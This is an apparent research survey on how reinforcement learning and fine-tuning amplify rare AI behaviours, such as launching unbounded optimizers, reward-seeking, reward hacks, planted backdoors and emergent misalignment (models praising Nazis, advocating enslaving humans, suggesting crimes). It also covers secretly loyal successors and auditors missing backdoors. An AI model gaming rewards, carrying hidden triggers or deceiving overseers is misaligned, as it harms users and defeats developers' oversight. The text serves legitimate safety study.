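In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, David Johnston compared the result to adversarial images, where a tiny change to a picture can make a classifier give almost any answer. Checking images at several scales helps against such changes, so he wondered whether a KL penalty could also be applied to text at several scales, from single tokens up to a high-level summary. A transcript of mutual silence may look fairly likely token by token, but "the teacher ignored the student for the whole lesson" is a very strange summary. He noted that someone would need to test whether odd outputs have improbable summaries.

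The idea could work only with a separate model of what summaries should look like. Summarizing merges many transcripts into one description, so by the data-processing inequality it can't increase the KL divergence. If the teacher is within 10 nats of Mixtral on full transcripts, its summaries are within 10 nats of summaries of Mixtral's transcripts. A model trained directly on summaries of human lessons might assign this behavior a much lower probability. Johnston expects a penalty measured against the true human policy to catch such cases automatically, but nobody can compute that penalty.

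### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose using a pessimistic imitator instead, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over its hypotheses about the demonstrator, so it gives an action some probability if even one hypothesis does. The pessimistic imitator uses the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives the action, so it won't take an action if one of those hypotheses gives it zero probability.

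Suppose two hypotheses about a ward manager are both plausible:

| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a nurse from another ward | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Leave the shift unfilled | 30% | 39% | 30% |
| Launch a search program | 0% | 1% | 0% |

The last column adds up to 90%. With the remaining 10% probability, the imitator asks the manager what to do. The more the hypotheses disagree, the more often it asks. After an unprecedented event, where modified copies disagree with the originals, it may ask nearly every time.

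The imitator ranks hypotheses by weight and keeps each one as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every hypothesis ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more hypotheses and makes the imitator more cautious. If the true demonstrator is one of the hypotheses and has a starting weight of w, the probability that it is never dropped is at least 1 − α/w, which is 99% when w is one in 1,000 and α is one in 100,000.

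As long as the true demonstrator is on the list, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A policy's log ratio to the imitator is therefore at least as large as its log ratio to the demonstrator, so a policy within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never take an action, the imitator gives it zero probability, so no policy within a finite budget ever takes it. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

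The guarantee is strongest for things demonstrators never do. If they launch a maximizer once in a million episodes, then by the earlier arithmetic, a budget of one nat against the pessimistic imitator may still permit launches in up to 9.5% of episodes. Imitating people who automate research and occasionally launch optimizers would not solve that problem.

### What the help costs

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator asks less and less often. If θ is the chance of asking at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12), where |A| is the number of available actions. That sum is finite, so θ must shrink towards zero, but the bound can be enormous.

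The paper's toy example shows how loose the bound is. A travel agent chooses restaurant features for three clients, who quit if the choices stop matching their tastes. The imitator starts with about half a million hypotheses about the agent, and α is 10⁻¹⁴. If all the hypotheses start out equally likely, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. In 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. About three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, and the imitator asked for help on roughly 4% of those.

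The same paper also proves that events which are very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely when the imitator acts and asks for help. That bound is just as loose. With the toy example's figures, it is useful only if the event's original probability is below about e^(−6 × 10¹⁶), even for a single step. The paper describes the worst-case quartic dependence on 1/w as a weakness and leaves open whether a better rate is possible.

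A bigger problem is that the true demonstrator has to be among the hypotheses. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this is often infeasible, since any computational model of a person will be wrong somewhere. They also have no general method for estimating w, and a designer needs that estimate to choose α.

This approach also limits what the AI can do. One commenter on the paper by Cohen and colleagues objected that the plan works only until somebody wants the AI to do something its demonstrators couldn't. Someone replied that if people can extrapolate from past rewards, they can probably extrapolate from normal behaviour too. The commenter answered that reward generalizes further, because a person can recognize a cure for malaria even if no person would have taken the steps that led to it. The objection seems right for the most ambitious tasks. Cohen and colleagues aim only for "non-catastrophic,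 decently-superhuman performance" and acknowledge that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could limit what an AI achieves.

### Has anyone built one?

When the paper came out, nobody knew how to approximate the pessimistic imitator with a practical amount of compute. An obvious shortcut is to train several models and take the lowest probability any of them gives. The authors think this might be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover all the hypotheses that matter.

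Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, provide a method close to this shortcut that developers can run today. It takes k models, of which at least s should be safe, though nobody has to know which:

1. Pick one of the models at random and sample an output from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of all k.
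4. If the output is rejected, try again, up to R times. If every attempt fails, return nothing.

With s = 1, step 3 uses the single lowest probability, as the pessimistic imitator does. Under any definition of harmful, the chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. If three of five models launch a maximizer once in a million episodes and R is 10, the combined system does so at most once in 100,000 episodes.

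The drawback is that the system often returns nothing. If Z is the sum, over all outputs, of the average of the s lowest probabilities, the chance of returning nothing is (1 − Z)^R. When R is 10, that chance is about 3% if Z is 0.3, but 90% if Z is 0.01. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. Their experiments used artificial distributions and image generators.

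The method also needs models that don't share a fault. Models pretrained on similar text may give similar probability to the same simple behaviour after a novel event, and models fine-tuned on the same reward may all have amplified that behaviour. Consensus among them would then offer little protection.

Another option is to make the reward model pessimistic without changing the imitator. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model so that it doesn't overrate outputs. Policies trained on it did better without KL regularization than with it, and performed well despite moving far from the reference model. That is encouraging for preventing reward hacking, but the method no longer compares the policy with human behaviour, so it relies entirely on the reward model being pessimistic about the right things.

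In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) replace the weighing of hypotheses with a measure of distance between situations. Their agent asks a mentor for help when nothing in its experience is close enough to the current situation. They prove that its average shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking both fall to zero, even when some mistakes are permanent. But progress can be very slow when situations differ in many ways. When they differ along ten dimensions, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about four million times as many steps.

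Ebtekar and Cohen offer a design with a guarantee much like that of the pessimistic imitator. Their agent normally earns rewards between 0 and 1, but its beliefs allow for a reward as low as −L, where L is large. After a simple event that has never happened before, the agent can't rule out the hypothesis that everything from now on earns −L. This lowers its expected reward, and when that falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. The trouble in the earlier theorem also comes from a hypothesis that fits all the data so far and then predicts something new, but here that kind of hypothesis makes the agent cautious.

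If L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), for some constant C, the agent's optimizing part never triggers E before a mentor has. For this guarantee to cover events that take 20 more bits to describe, L must be about a million times larger, and the bound on how often the mentor has to step in grows in proportion. The agent isn't computable, and Ebtekar and Cohen list practical approximations as future work. They also leave open what happens if the agent builds a successor without the safeguard, since a mentor who takes control of the original may be unable to stop the successor.

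## How does reinforcement learning make a rare trait common?

KL limits restrict where training can end, but whether a rare behaviour grows, and how long that takes, depends on the updates that reinforcement learning makes along the way. A *trait* here is any property that an episode either has or lacks, such as launching a maximizer. A trait spreads if the episodes that have it score above average. A starting frequency of one in a million slows the spread surprisingly little under some kinds of update and almost stops it under others.

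### A constant rise in the log-odds

Let p be the probability that an episode has the trait, and suppose that episodes with the trait score g more on average than episodes without it. The log-odds, z = ln[p/(1 − p)], is the easiest quantity to follow. It is about −13.8 when p is one in a million, −6.9 when p is one in 1,000, and 0 when p is one half.

1. If episodes without the trait score r₀ on average, the average over all episodes is r₀ + pg.
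2. When z rises slightly, p rises by p(1 − p) times as much. The average reward therefore rises by p(1 − p)g per unit of z. This slope is the ordinary gradient.
3. The *natural gradient* divides the slope by p(1 − p), which measures how much the policy's behaviour changes as z changes.
4. Under natural-gradient updates, z therefore rises at a constant rate, g.

A trait that starts at one in 1,000 takes 6.9/g units of training time to reach one half. A trait a thousand times rarer, starting at one in a million, takes only twice as long, or 13.8/g.

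*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas et al., 2026) gives the same result for any number of competing behaviours. Each behaviour's share grows in proportion to its current size and to how far its reward exceeds the average. This is the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing strategies. After time t, the odds of the better-rewarded trait have grown by a factor of exp(gt), the same factor as at the optimum for a KL penalty with λ = 1/t.

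### Ordinary gradients are much slower

Without the division in step 3, a rare trait holds back its own growth. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives both speeds for a policy that chooses between two branches. With a fixed reward gap, p grows at a rate of p(1 − p)g under the natural gradient and [p(1 − p)]²g under the ordinary one. Solving the two equations gives these times to reach one half, in units where g is 1:

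| Starting probability | Natural gradient | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 1,013 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | about a million |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 | about a billion |

The growth in times down each column is more informative than the differences between the columns, because their learning rates aren't comparable. Under the ordinary gradient, a trait that is a thousand times rarer takes about a thousand times as long.

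*Tropical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for a task that requires d correct decisions in a row, each with a starting probability of ρ. Early in training, the logarithm of the success rate rises by less than 2dηρ^d per update, where η is the learning rate. With six decisions at 10% each and a learning rate of 1, doubling the success rate takes more than 57,000 updates. Training on the logarithm of the expected reward removes this delay because the slope is no longer multiplied by the tiny success rate. Developers have good reason to use this objective, since it helps models learn problems they almost never solve, but it would also help a model learn to launch a maximizer if launches were rare and well rewarded.

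DeepSeek's practice of dividing rewards by their group's standard deviation makes less difference. When exactly one answer in a group of 16 passes, the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the division makes the update about four times as large. This is only a constant factor, and it applies only to groups in which the behaviour appeared.

When a rare trait earns exactly the same reward as a common one, the natural gradient keeps the ratio between them constant, while the ordinary gradient makes the common one increasingly dominant. Geodesic, a group that studies the state of models just before heavy reinforcement learning, showed this with a toy model of three actions, two of which earned the same high reward. Each action's update is proportional to its probability multiplied by its advantage over the average. The two good actions have equal advantages, so whichever starts out more likely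 gets the larger update and comes to dominate. If launching a maximizer scores no better than competent ordinary work, ordinary gradients should therefore make it rarer relative to that work.

### Behaviour the model never samples

The equations so far describe an average over all possible episodes. Real training uses only the episodes the model produces, so it can't directly reinforce a trait that appears in none of them. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* says that exploration determines which parts of the motivation-space "the reward function ever gets to evaluate".

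A run of 100 updates with 512 episodes each samples 51,200 episodes. If the trait's rate stays where it started, a one-in-1,000 trait will appear about 51 times, which is plenty to reinforce. A one-in-a-million trait will appear 0.05 times on average, so about 19 in 20 such runs would never sample it, however high its reward.

This sampling floor is lower in longer runs. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 episodes each, or about 5.3 million episodes, so a one-in-a-million trait would be expected to appear about five times. The floor also depends on which tasks the developers train on. The model in the earlier example launches a maximizer in one request in 100,000 overall but in 1% of research jobs. If its developers train it only on research jobs, 51,200 episodes will contain about 512 launches. Developers tend to use reinforcement learning on hard tasks with checkable scores, so a low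 rate over ordinary requests is poor evidence that a trait is below the floor.

The effect of a single lucky sample depends on how the trait is spread over the text. If a launch depends on one very unlikely token, clipping lets the rate rise only to about 1.2 in a million, and the run will probably end before a second sample. But a one-in-a-million episode could also consist of 40 tokens that each had a 71% chance. Each of those chances can rise by a factor of 1.2, to 85%, which raises the episode's chance to about one in 680, so further samples come quickly.

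Chance therefore matters a great deal when a trait starts out rare. Geodesic simulated twenty training runs from a starting point where two actions were equally likely and equally rewarded. The runs ended with quite different mixtures of the two actions, depending on which one the policy sampled early. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced the spread. In another simulation, one action completed a task faithfully and the other gamed the reward. From some starting points, training with exact gradients led to the faithful action, but some of the sampled runs led to the gaming action. One clean training run is thus weak evidence that a second run with the same recipe will also be clean.

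### How a trait can grow unseen

If a model stored a separate number for every output in a table, the sampling floor would be close to an absolute barrier. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) note in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that a trait no output displays can't rise or fall in such a table. But a neural network stores its behaviour in shared weights, so an update that reinforces one behaviour changes others too.

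The size of this side effect follows from a first-order approximation:

1. An update moves the weights by the learning rate multiplied by the sum, over the sampled episodes, of each episode's advantage times the gradient of its log probability.
2. A small move in the weights changes the trait's log-odds by the product of that move with the gradient of the log-odds.
3. Each sampled episode therefore changes the trait's log-odds by the learning rate, times the episode's advantage, times the overlap between the two gradients.

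The overlap is large when the weights that make the sampled episode more likely also make the trait more likely. When the overlap is negative, training suppresses the trait. The product has no factor of p, so the steep penalty for rarity under the ordinary gradient disappears. A trait at one in a million can gain log-odds from other behaviour as quickly as a trait at one in 1,000.

Suppose rewarding ordinary, aggressive code optimization raises the log-odds of launching a maximizer by 0.05 per update. The launch rate would then rise from one in a million to one half after about 276 updates. At 512 episodes per update, the first launch should appear when the rate is around one in 10,000, a hundred times its starting value. A developer who watched the training episodes for launches would see none during that hundredfold rise.

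Reinforcement learning can also make a trait more common by reinforcing its separate steps. Suppose building a working maximizer takes six steps, and the model has an independent 10% chance of taking each one. It then completes all six in one in a million episodes. But each step may also be useful in other tasks. Software work, for example, often involves writing a scoring function, running a job in the background and requesting wider permissions. If training on unrelated tasks raises the chance of each step to 50%, the model completes the full sequence in one in 64 episodes, even though no training episode contained it. In practice the steps won't be independent, and a model that has learned to avoid the whole sequence may stop partway.

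The size of the overlaps in any particular model has to be measured, because these calculations don't determine it. The overlap between optimizing code and launching maximizers could be negligible.

### Keeping accounts of a trait

Soubki and colleagues describe a trait's total change with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let ω be an output's probability after an update divided by its probability before, and let s be 1 for outputs with the trait and 0 for the rest. The trait's rate, T, then changes by

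ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance between being reinforced and having the trait. This is the Price equation, which George Price derived in 1970 for the change in an average trait from one generation to the next. A second term covers traits whose measurement itself shifts during training, such as a direction in the model's internal activations. It is zero for anything that can be judged from the output alone.

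For a yes-or-no trait, the equation means that each update multiplies the trait's rate by the average of ω over the outputs that have the trait. The amplification factor for a whole training run is the product of these averages.

Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common even when the reward doesn't directly favour it. In an exact test with 8,192 possible prompt-output pairs, Soubki and colleagues rewarded only a hidden quality and made a separate trait correlate with it. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative, an effect they call *hitchhiking*. They also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic where the prompt included someone's suggested answer, and rewarded only correctness. The equation closely tracked the change in how much wrong suggestions swayed the model.

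The Price equation is an identity, so it accounts for growth through shared weights as well as through sampling, but its covariance term is hard to estimate. In the arithmetic experiment, the researchers averaged over 2,048 sampled responses for each update. If none of the responses has the trait, the estimated covariance is exactly zero, so the method misses the hundredfold unseen rise, just as the developer did. A developer could instead keep a collection of written episodes that contain the trait and calculate ω for each, which requires only the model's probabilities before and after the update. The answer would then depend on whether the collection resembles the ways the model itself would launch a maximizer.

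Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a formal framework for quantifying which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers verified it across different reinforcement learning pipelines and models. They aim to find the pressures that make misaligned traits spread, so that developers can remove those pressures. They also hope that measurements will give common ground to a debate that has so far relied on qualitative arguments.

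The framework predicts that, with total compute held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. This prediction is directly relevant to maximizers.

### Why variety favours general strategies

*Reward-seeking* means doing what the model believes its grader will reward, even against the wishes of users or developers. It is the standard example of a general strategy because every training task has a grader. *Physics of RL*, an earlier blog post, uses a toy model to analyze when reward-seeking should beat learning a separate skill for each task.

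The model sorts episodes into those with reward-seeking reasoning and those without. Each kind has its own success rate, which improves with practice, and the kind the policy uses more often gets more practice. On a single task, reward-seeking can become dominant if it starts with a higher success rate and keeps the lead for long enough, or if it starts with an equal success rate and improves faster. Otherwise the task-specific skill catches up, the reward gap closes and reward-seeking stops becoming more common.

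Suppose a system is being trained to fill rotas, and launching a search program at first scores 0.4 more than its own attempts. As the system gets better at filling rotas itself, this advantage decays exponentially, with a time constant of 20 units of training. Under natural-gradient updates, the log-odds of a launch rise by 0.4 × 20 = 8 over a long run. If the probability of a launch starts at one in a million, it levels off at 0.3%.

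Now suppose the developers split the same amount of training between rotas and delivery routes, and practice at one doesn't help with the other. The system gets half as much practice at each, so the search program keeps its advantage for twice as long. If the habit of launching a search program carries over fully between the tasks, the log-odds of launching one rise by 16, and the system ends up doing so in about 90% of episodes.

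The result depends on what carries over between tasks. If practice at rotas made the system just as good at routes, the second task would change nothing. If the launching habit didn't carry over, each task would have half the training pressure acting for twice as long, and the launch rate would again end at 0.3%. The prediction therefore applies to strategies that transfer better than the skills they compete with. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that widely applicable patterns of thought should do well because training reinforces them in more circumstances.

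In *Physics of RL*, training on a greater variety of environments can make reward-seeking dominate even when its starting probability is low. On a log-log plot, the number of environments needed against the starting probability is nearly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in that probability multiplies the number needed by a roughly constant factor. The post trains until nothing changes, whereas Trait Selection Decomposition makes its prediction for a fixed amount of compute. Fixed compute is closer to the choice developers face, because adding an environment usually leaves less training time for the others.

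The post warns against taking the details of its toy model too seriously. The model assumes that skill at a task never helps the reward-seeking version of the same task, and that transfers between environments add up. One commenter wanted it to include a penalty for learning each skill. If reward-seeking works only on top of the task-specific skill, training might just as well develop that skill further and never develop reward-seeking. Evidence from real models is also mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI measured a rise in reward-seeking, but vigji did not replicate it on the open model Olmo 3 (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026).

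*Physics of RL* says its reasoning applies to any pattern that helps on enough of the training tasks, and gives power-seeking as an example. Launching a maximizer seems to be another example, since nearly the same short instruction works for rotas, delivery routes and chip layouts. The commenter's objection is weaker here, because a search program needs a way to score rotas but not a good ward manager's knowledge of how to fill them. Launching a maximizer does require tools and a score that a program can compute, so training on essays or conversation would do little to favour it.

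### How much does the starting point decide?

A low starting rate keeps a trait from becoming common in some of these toy models but only delays its rise in others. In Geodesic's toy model, rewards are fixed, and under exact gradients the policy always converges on the action with the highest reward. In one example, the policy can solve 80% of its tasks faithfully, for an average reward of 0.8, or use a hack that always works, for a reward of 1. When the hack starts out rare, the policy learns the faithful solution first and then shifts to the hack.

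The delay can be long enough to mislead developers. Suppose the model initially succeeds faithfully in 1% of episodes, hacks in one in a million and fails in the rest. Under natural-gradient updates, faithful work overtakes failure after about 6 units of training, but the hack doesn't overtake faithful work until 46. A developer who stops at 20 units finds a hack in about one episode in 180, but by 60 units, 94% of episodes contain one. The delay would be much longer under ordinary gradients.

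In *Physics of RL*, by contrast, the advantage can run out, so the starting rate can decide the final result. The single-task rota training that left a one-in-a-million trait at 0.3% would have taken a one-in-1,000 trait to 75%. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps* describes an even stronger form of protection. In its model, the reward gap between two branches depends on how often the policy uses each, because the internal features adapt to the current mixture. Below some threshold, the rarer branch performs worse and dies out, even though it would have taken over if it had started above the threshold. A clumsy, seldom-used habit of building optimizers might be stuck below such a threshold, and supervised training on good examples could push it over.

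Experiments on reasoning give some support to the view that training works mostly with what the base model already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning selects among strategies the model saw during pretraining, and that improving those strategies is sometimes only a secondary source of the gains. Reinforcement learning can also route different problems to different strategies. This would be hard to detect for maximizers, because training could leave the launch rate near zero on easy tasks and raise it to nearly 100% on the few hard ones where a search program helps.

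The starting mixture matters most when the reward can't distinguish between two traits. Geodesic simulated a model with two effective motives, one aligned and one misaligned, which produced identical behaviour during training and different behaviour in new situations. Three runs with different starting mixtures looked the same throughout training, but only the run that began with more of the aligned motive behaved well afterwards. Barzdukas and colleagues produced a similar effect in language models that they had deliberately built as such mixtures. A model that avoids launching maximizers because it regards them as dangerous could likewise look the same in training as one that avoids them because they don't yet help. The two would behave differently once a search program became useful.

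### A planted behaviour

The clearest demonstration of near-total amplification in a language model comes from security research. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) studied versions of Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 that contained a planted behaviour. Before reinforcement learning, the behaviour succeeded in 0–0.2% of cases. Afterwards, it succeeded in 40–98% of cases on inputs like those in training and in 13–30% on held-out inputs. Zhang used ordinary reinforcement learning, leaving the data, reward function and training loss unmodified.

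Even a rise from 0.2% to 40% is a 200-fold increase, and the factor would be larger if the starting rate were below 0.2%. The trait spread well beyond the training tasks, but it was much weaker on held-out inputs. It was also hard to detect. Only 4.5% of the cases that AI auditors flagged were real instances of the problem, even after Zhang had repeatedly refined the auditors' instructions.

A planted behaviour that earns reward is close to the most favourable case possible for amplification. It earned more than the model's own attempts, so reinforcement learning favoured it from the first sample onwards. Planting also installs the whole behaviour, so the model doesn't have to find six separate steps in the right order by chance or practise until the behaviour earns reward. A rate of 0.2% is also far above the sampling floor, since it gives about 100 appearances in 51,200 episodes.

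A maximizer that a model builds on its own initiative starts with fewer of these advantages. The first attempts may crash, search the wrong space or score worse than doing the job directly, in which case training will make them rarer. But this disadvantage shrinks as models become better programmers. If a model launches a search program once in 1,000 hard tasks and usually botches it, reinforcement learning has few successes to reinforce. Once the same model can write search programs that work the first time, it may still launch them only once in 1,000 tasks, but each launch now earns more reward than the alternatives, so the next round of training can make launches more common.

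## Can a small supervised fine-tune bring out behaviour that was almost absent?

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a rare behaviour only when the model happens to produce it, or indirectly through shared weights. Supervised fine-tuning can train the behaviour directly because someone supplies the responses. It also has no reward and usually no KL term. For each prompt x and supplied response y, training lowers the loss −ln π(y|x), which doesn't involve any other prompt.

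A behaviour's initial rarity hardly slows supervised fine-tuning on it. Let p be the probability that the model shows the demonstrated behaviour on the training prompts, and let z be its log-odds.

1. The loss is −ln p, which falls at a rate of 1 − p as z rises.
2. Under ordinary gradient updates, z therefore rises at a rate of 1 − p, which is close to 1 while the behaviour is rare.
3. Solving this equation, the behaviour reaches one half after about 7.9 units of training if it starts at one in 1,000, and after about 14.8 if it starts at one in a million.

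With supervised fine-tuning, a behaviour that starts a thousand times rarer takes less than twice as long to bring out, whereas it took about a thousand times as long under the ordinary gradient in reinforcement learning.

A model trained on examples of launching maximizers would probably launch them. A dataset that has nothing to do with maximizers is more worrying, because it can still change what the model does on other prompts, through the same gradient overlaps that let a trait grow unseen in reinforcement learning. A run on 5,400 examples, 16 to a batch, makes about 338 updates. A behaviour that starts in one in a million answers would need to gain only 0.038 in log-odds per update to appear in a quarter of answers by the end of the run.

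### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that this kind of spillover can be large. They fine-tuned chat models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that a model trained this way praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice, in contexts unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues used the term *emergent misalignment* for broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples. *Nature* published a version of their work in January 2026.

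They also ran two controls, one with secure code and one with insecure code that the user had requested for harmless educational purposes, as Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) describe in *Follow the Gradient*. Neither had the same effect. The answers in the second control were identical to those in the harmful dataset, as Giordani (2025) notes in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*. The same code therefore had a different effect when the request gave a legitimate reason for writing it.

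The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and gave each question correct and incorrect answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on the incorrect answers in any of the fields, but not on the correct ones. Subtle errors had slightly more effect than obvious ones. After training on bad car maintenance advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

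In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) measured how often four smaller open models gave coherent but misaligned answers after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, and separately on harmless advice in the same fields. They then asked eight open-ended questions, usually 30 times each, and used an AI judge to identify the misaligned answers.

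| Model | Misaligned answers after harmless data | Misaligned answers after harmful data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0–0.42% | 23–27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0–0.42% | 21–27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0–0.42% | 17–28% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 25–35% |

A rate of 0.42% is one answer in 240. All the harmless fine-tunes together produced about three misaligned answers in 2,900, or 0.1%, while the harmful ones averaged 24%. That rate is roughly 230 times higher, but because the harmless rate is based on only three misaligned answers, the true factor could be anywhere from about 80 to 1,100. The ratio also compares fine-tuned models with each other, so it isn't strictly an amplification factor over the reference policy.

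### How much the effect varies

By contrast, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models. The effect was concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters. The four models in the table are all far smaller.

Some of the disagreement may come from measurement. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that most studies use the original evaluation method, whose rates depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the judge's thresholds. The method can also count a loss of ability as misalignment. They measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately across eight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. A model with an overall rate of 25% could therefore give a lot of bad medical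 advice without any change in behaviour related to maximizers.

The effect also depends on the prompt, in a fairly predictable way. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how far 822 questions from real chatbot users were from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful when the question was closer to the data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. This correlation uses averages over groups of up to 20 questions, which smooths out much of the noise. Changing the format of the data but not its content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as code, cut the misalignment rate by about half on average.

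If this pattern holds for maximizers, the choice of test matters a lot. Launching a search program is a coding task, so it may resemble writing insecure code more than a conversation about AI safety does. A model fine-tuned on insecure code could then become more likely to build maximizers with little change in how it talks about them, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Answers about power

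The results closest to endorsing a maximizer are answers about power and control. Vetter and colleagues mention that the original insecure-code model advocated enslaving humans. About a ninth of the 44 prompts in Wang and colleagues' evaluation concern power-seeking, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Models fine-tuned on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those fine-tuned on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

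But the OpenAI team's definition of misalignment covers malicious intent to harm or control humans and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. It explicitly excludes a desire for more power alone. A model could therefore start recommending unlimited optimization of a harmless-sounding goal and still score zero for misalignment.

In one question from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), a model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the model's own values. This is one of 4,174 questions, on topics that also include deception and power-seeking, so the overall rate of misaligned choices is weak evidence about successors in particular. The question is also about loyalty, not how hard the successor optimizes, and a successor with either loyalty could be a maximizer or a mild optimizer.

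### A character already in the model

Wang and colleagues propose an explanation for why fine-tuning on bad code can lead a model to talk of enslaving humans. In their account, the model learned to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious ones, and fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens those. A malicious character is more likely to write insecure code, so strengthening it lowers the training loss, but also makes the character's other behaviours more likely.

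They tested this idea in four steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into simpler features, on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. It had 2.1 million features, many of which match a recognizable topic or style.
2. They found the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad answers.
3. They added each of these to the original GPT-4o's activations and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers without making more than 10% of them incoherent.
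4. They subtracted the same features from the misaligned models, which then gave fewer misaligned answers.

The strongest feature, called the "toxic persona", responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. The increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main experiments. Some reasoning models rewarded for wrong answers also wrote about having a "bad boy" persona.

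Vetter and colleagues repeated the analysis on their four open models. About a fifth of the features they selected could cause misalignment when added, and one raised the misalignment rate in Gemma 3 27B to 62%, compared with 35% from fine-tuning. Features drawn at random from those that had shifted most almost never caused misalignment. Most of the effective features involved pursuing power and control and treating ethical constraints as obstacles, so this mechanism could plausibly affect attitudes to maximizers.

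These features can also reveal a shift towards bad behaviour that questionnaires miss. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o was already noticeably more active, but the model still scored 0% for misalignment.

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment isn't a general switch to an evil character. Fine-tuned models tended to give less harmful answers to questions further from the fine-tuning data, with an average correlation of −0.75 between harmfulness and distance. When models were instead told to be evil, the same questions showed no consistent relationship. The correlation averaged −0.08 and ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across models. This is a good argument against the view that fine-tuning replaces one character with another everywhere, but it doesn't rule out that fine-tuning brings out a malicious character most strongly on prompts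 that resemble its training data.

### Is the broad lesson easier to learn?

The persona account describes what fine-tuning amplifies, but it doesn't fully explain why the model doesn't simply learn to write bad code and otherwise behave as before.

In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights than narrow misalignment and is more stable, according to *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026). A KL penalty can keep the misalignment to the narrow task, but a little further training without the penalty makes it general again. Reddy and colleagues add that the general solution reaches a lower loss and has more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text.

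A toy calculation shows how a smaller weight change can favour the broad solution. Suppose a model has two adjustable weights. One, u, makes all its answers worse, and the other, v, affects only medical answers.

1. Let the log-odds of a bad medical answer rise by cu + v, and those of a bad answer elsewhere by cu. The constant c measures how strongly the shared weight affects behaviour.
2. Gradient descent on bad medical advice raises u in proportion to c, and v in proportion to 1.
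3. The shared part of the rise is therefore c²/(c² + 1) of the total.

If c is 3, the shared part is 90%. Raising the medical log-odds by 14 raises the others by 12.6, which takes a one-in-a-million behaviour to about 23%. If c is 1, the others rise by only 7, and the same behaviour reaches about one in 900. When c is 3, a purely narrow solution would also need a weight change about 3.2 times as large. With a strong shared feature, such as one for malicious characters, fine-tuning would therefore teach the broad behaviour by default.

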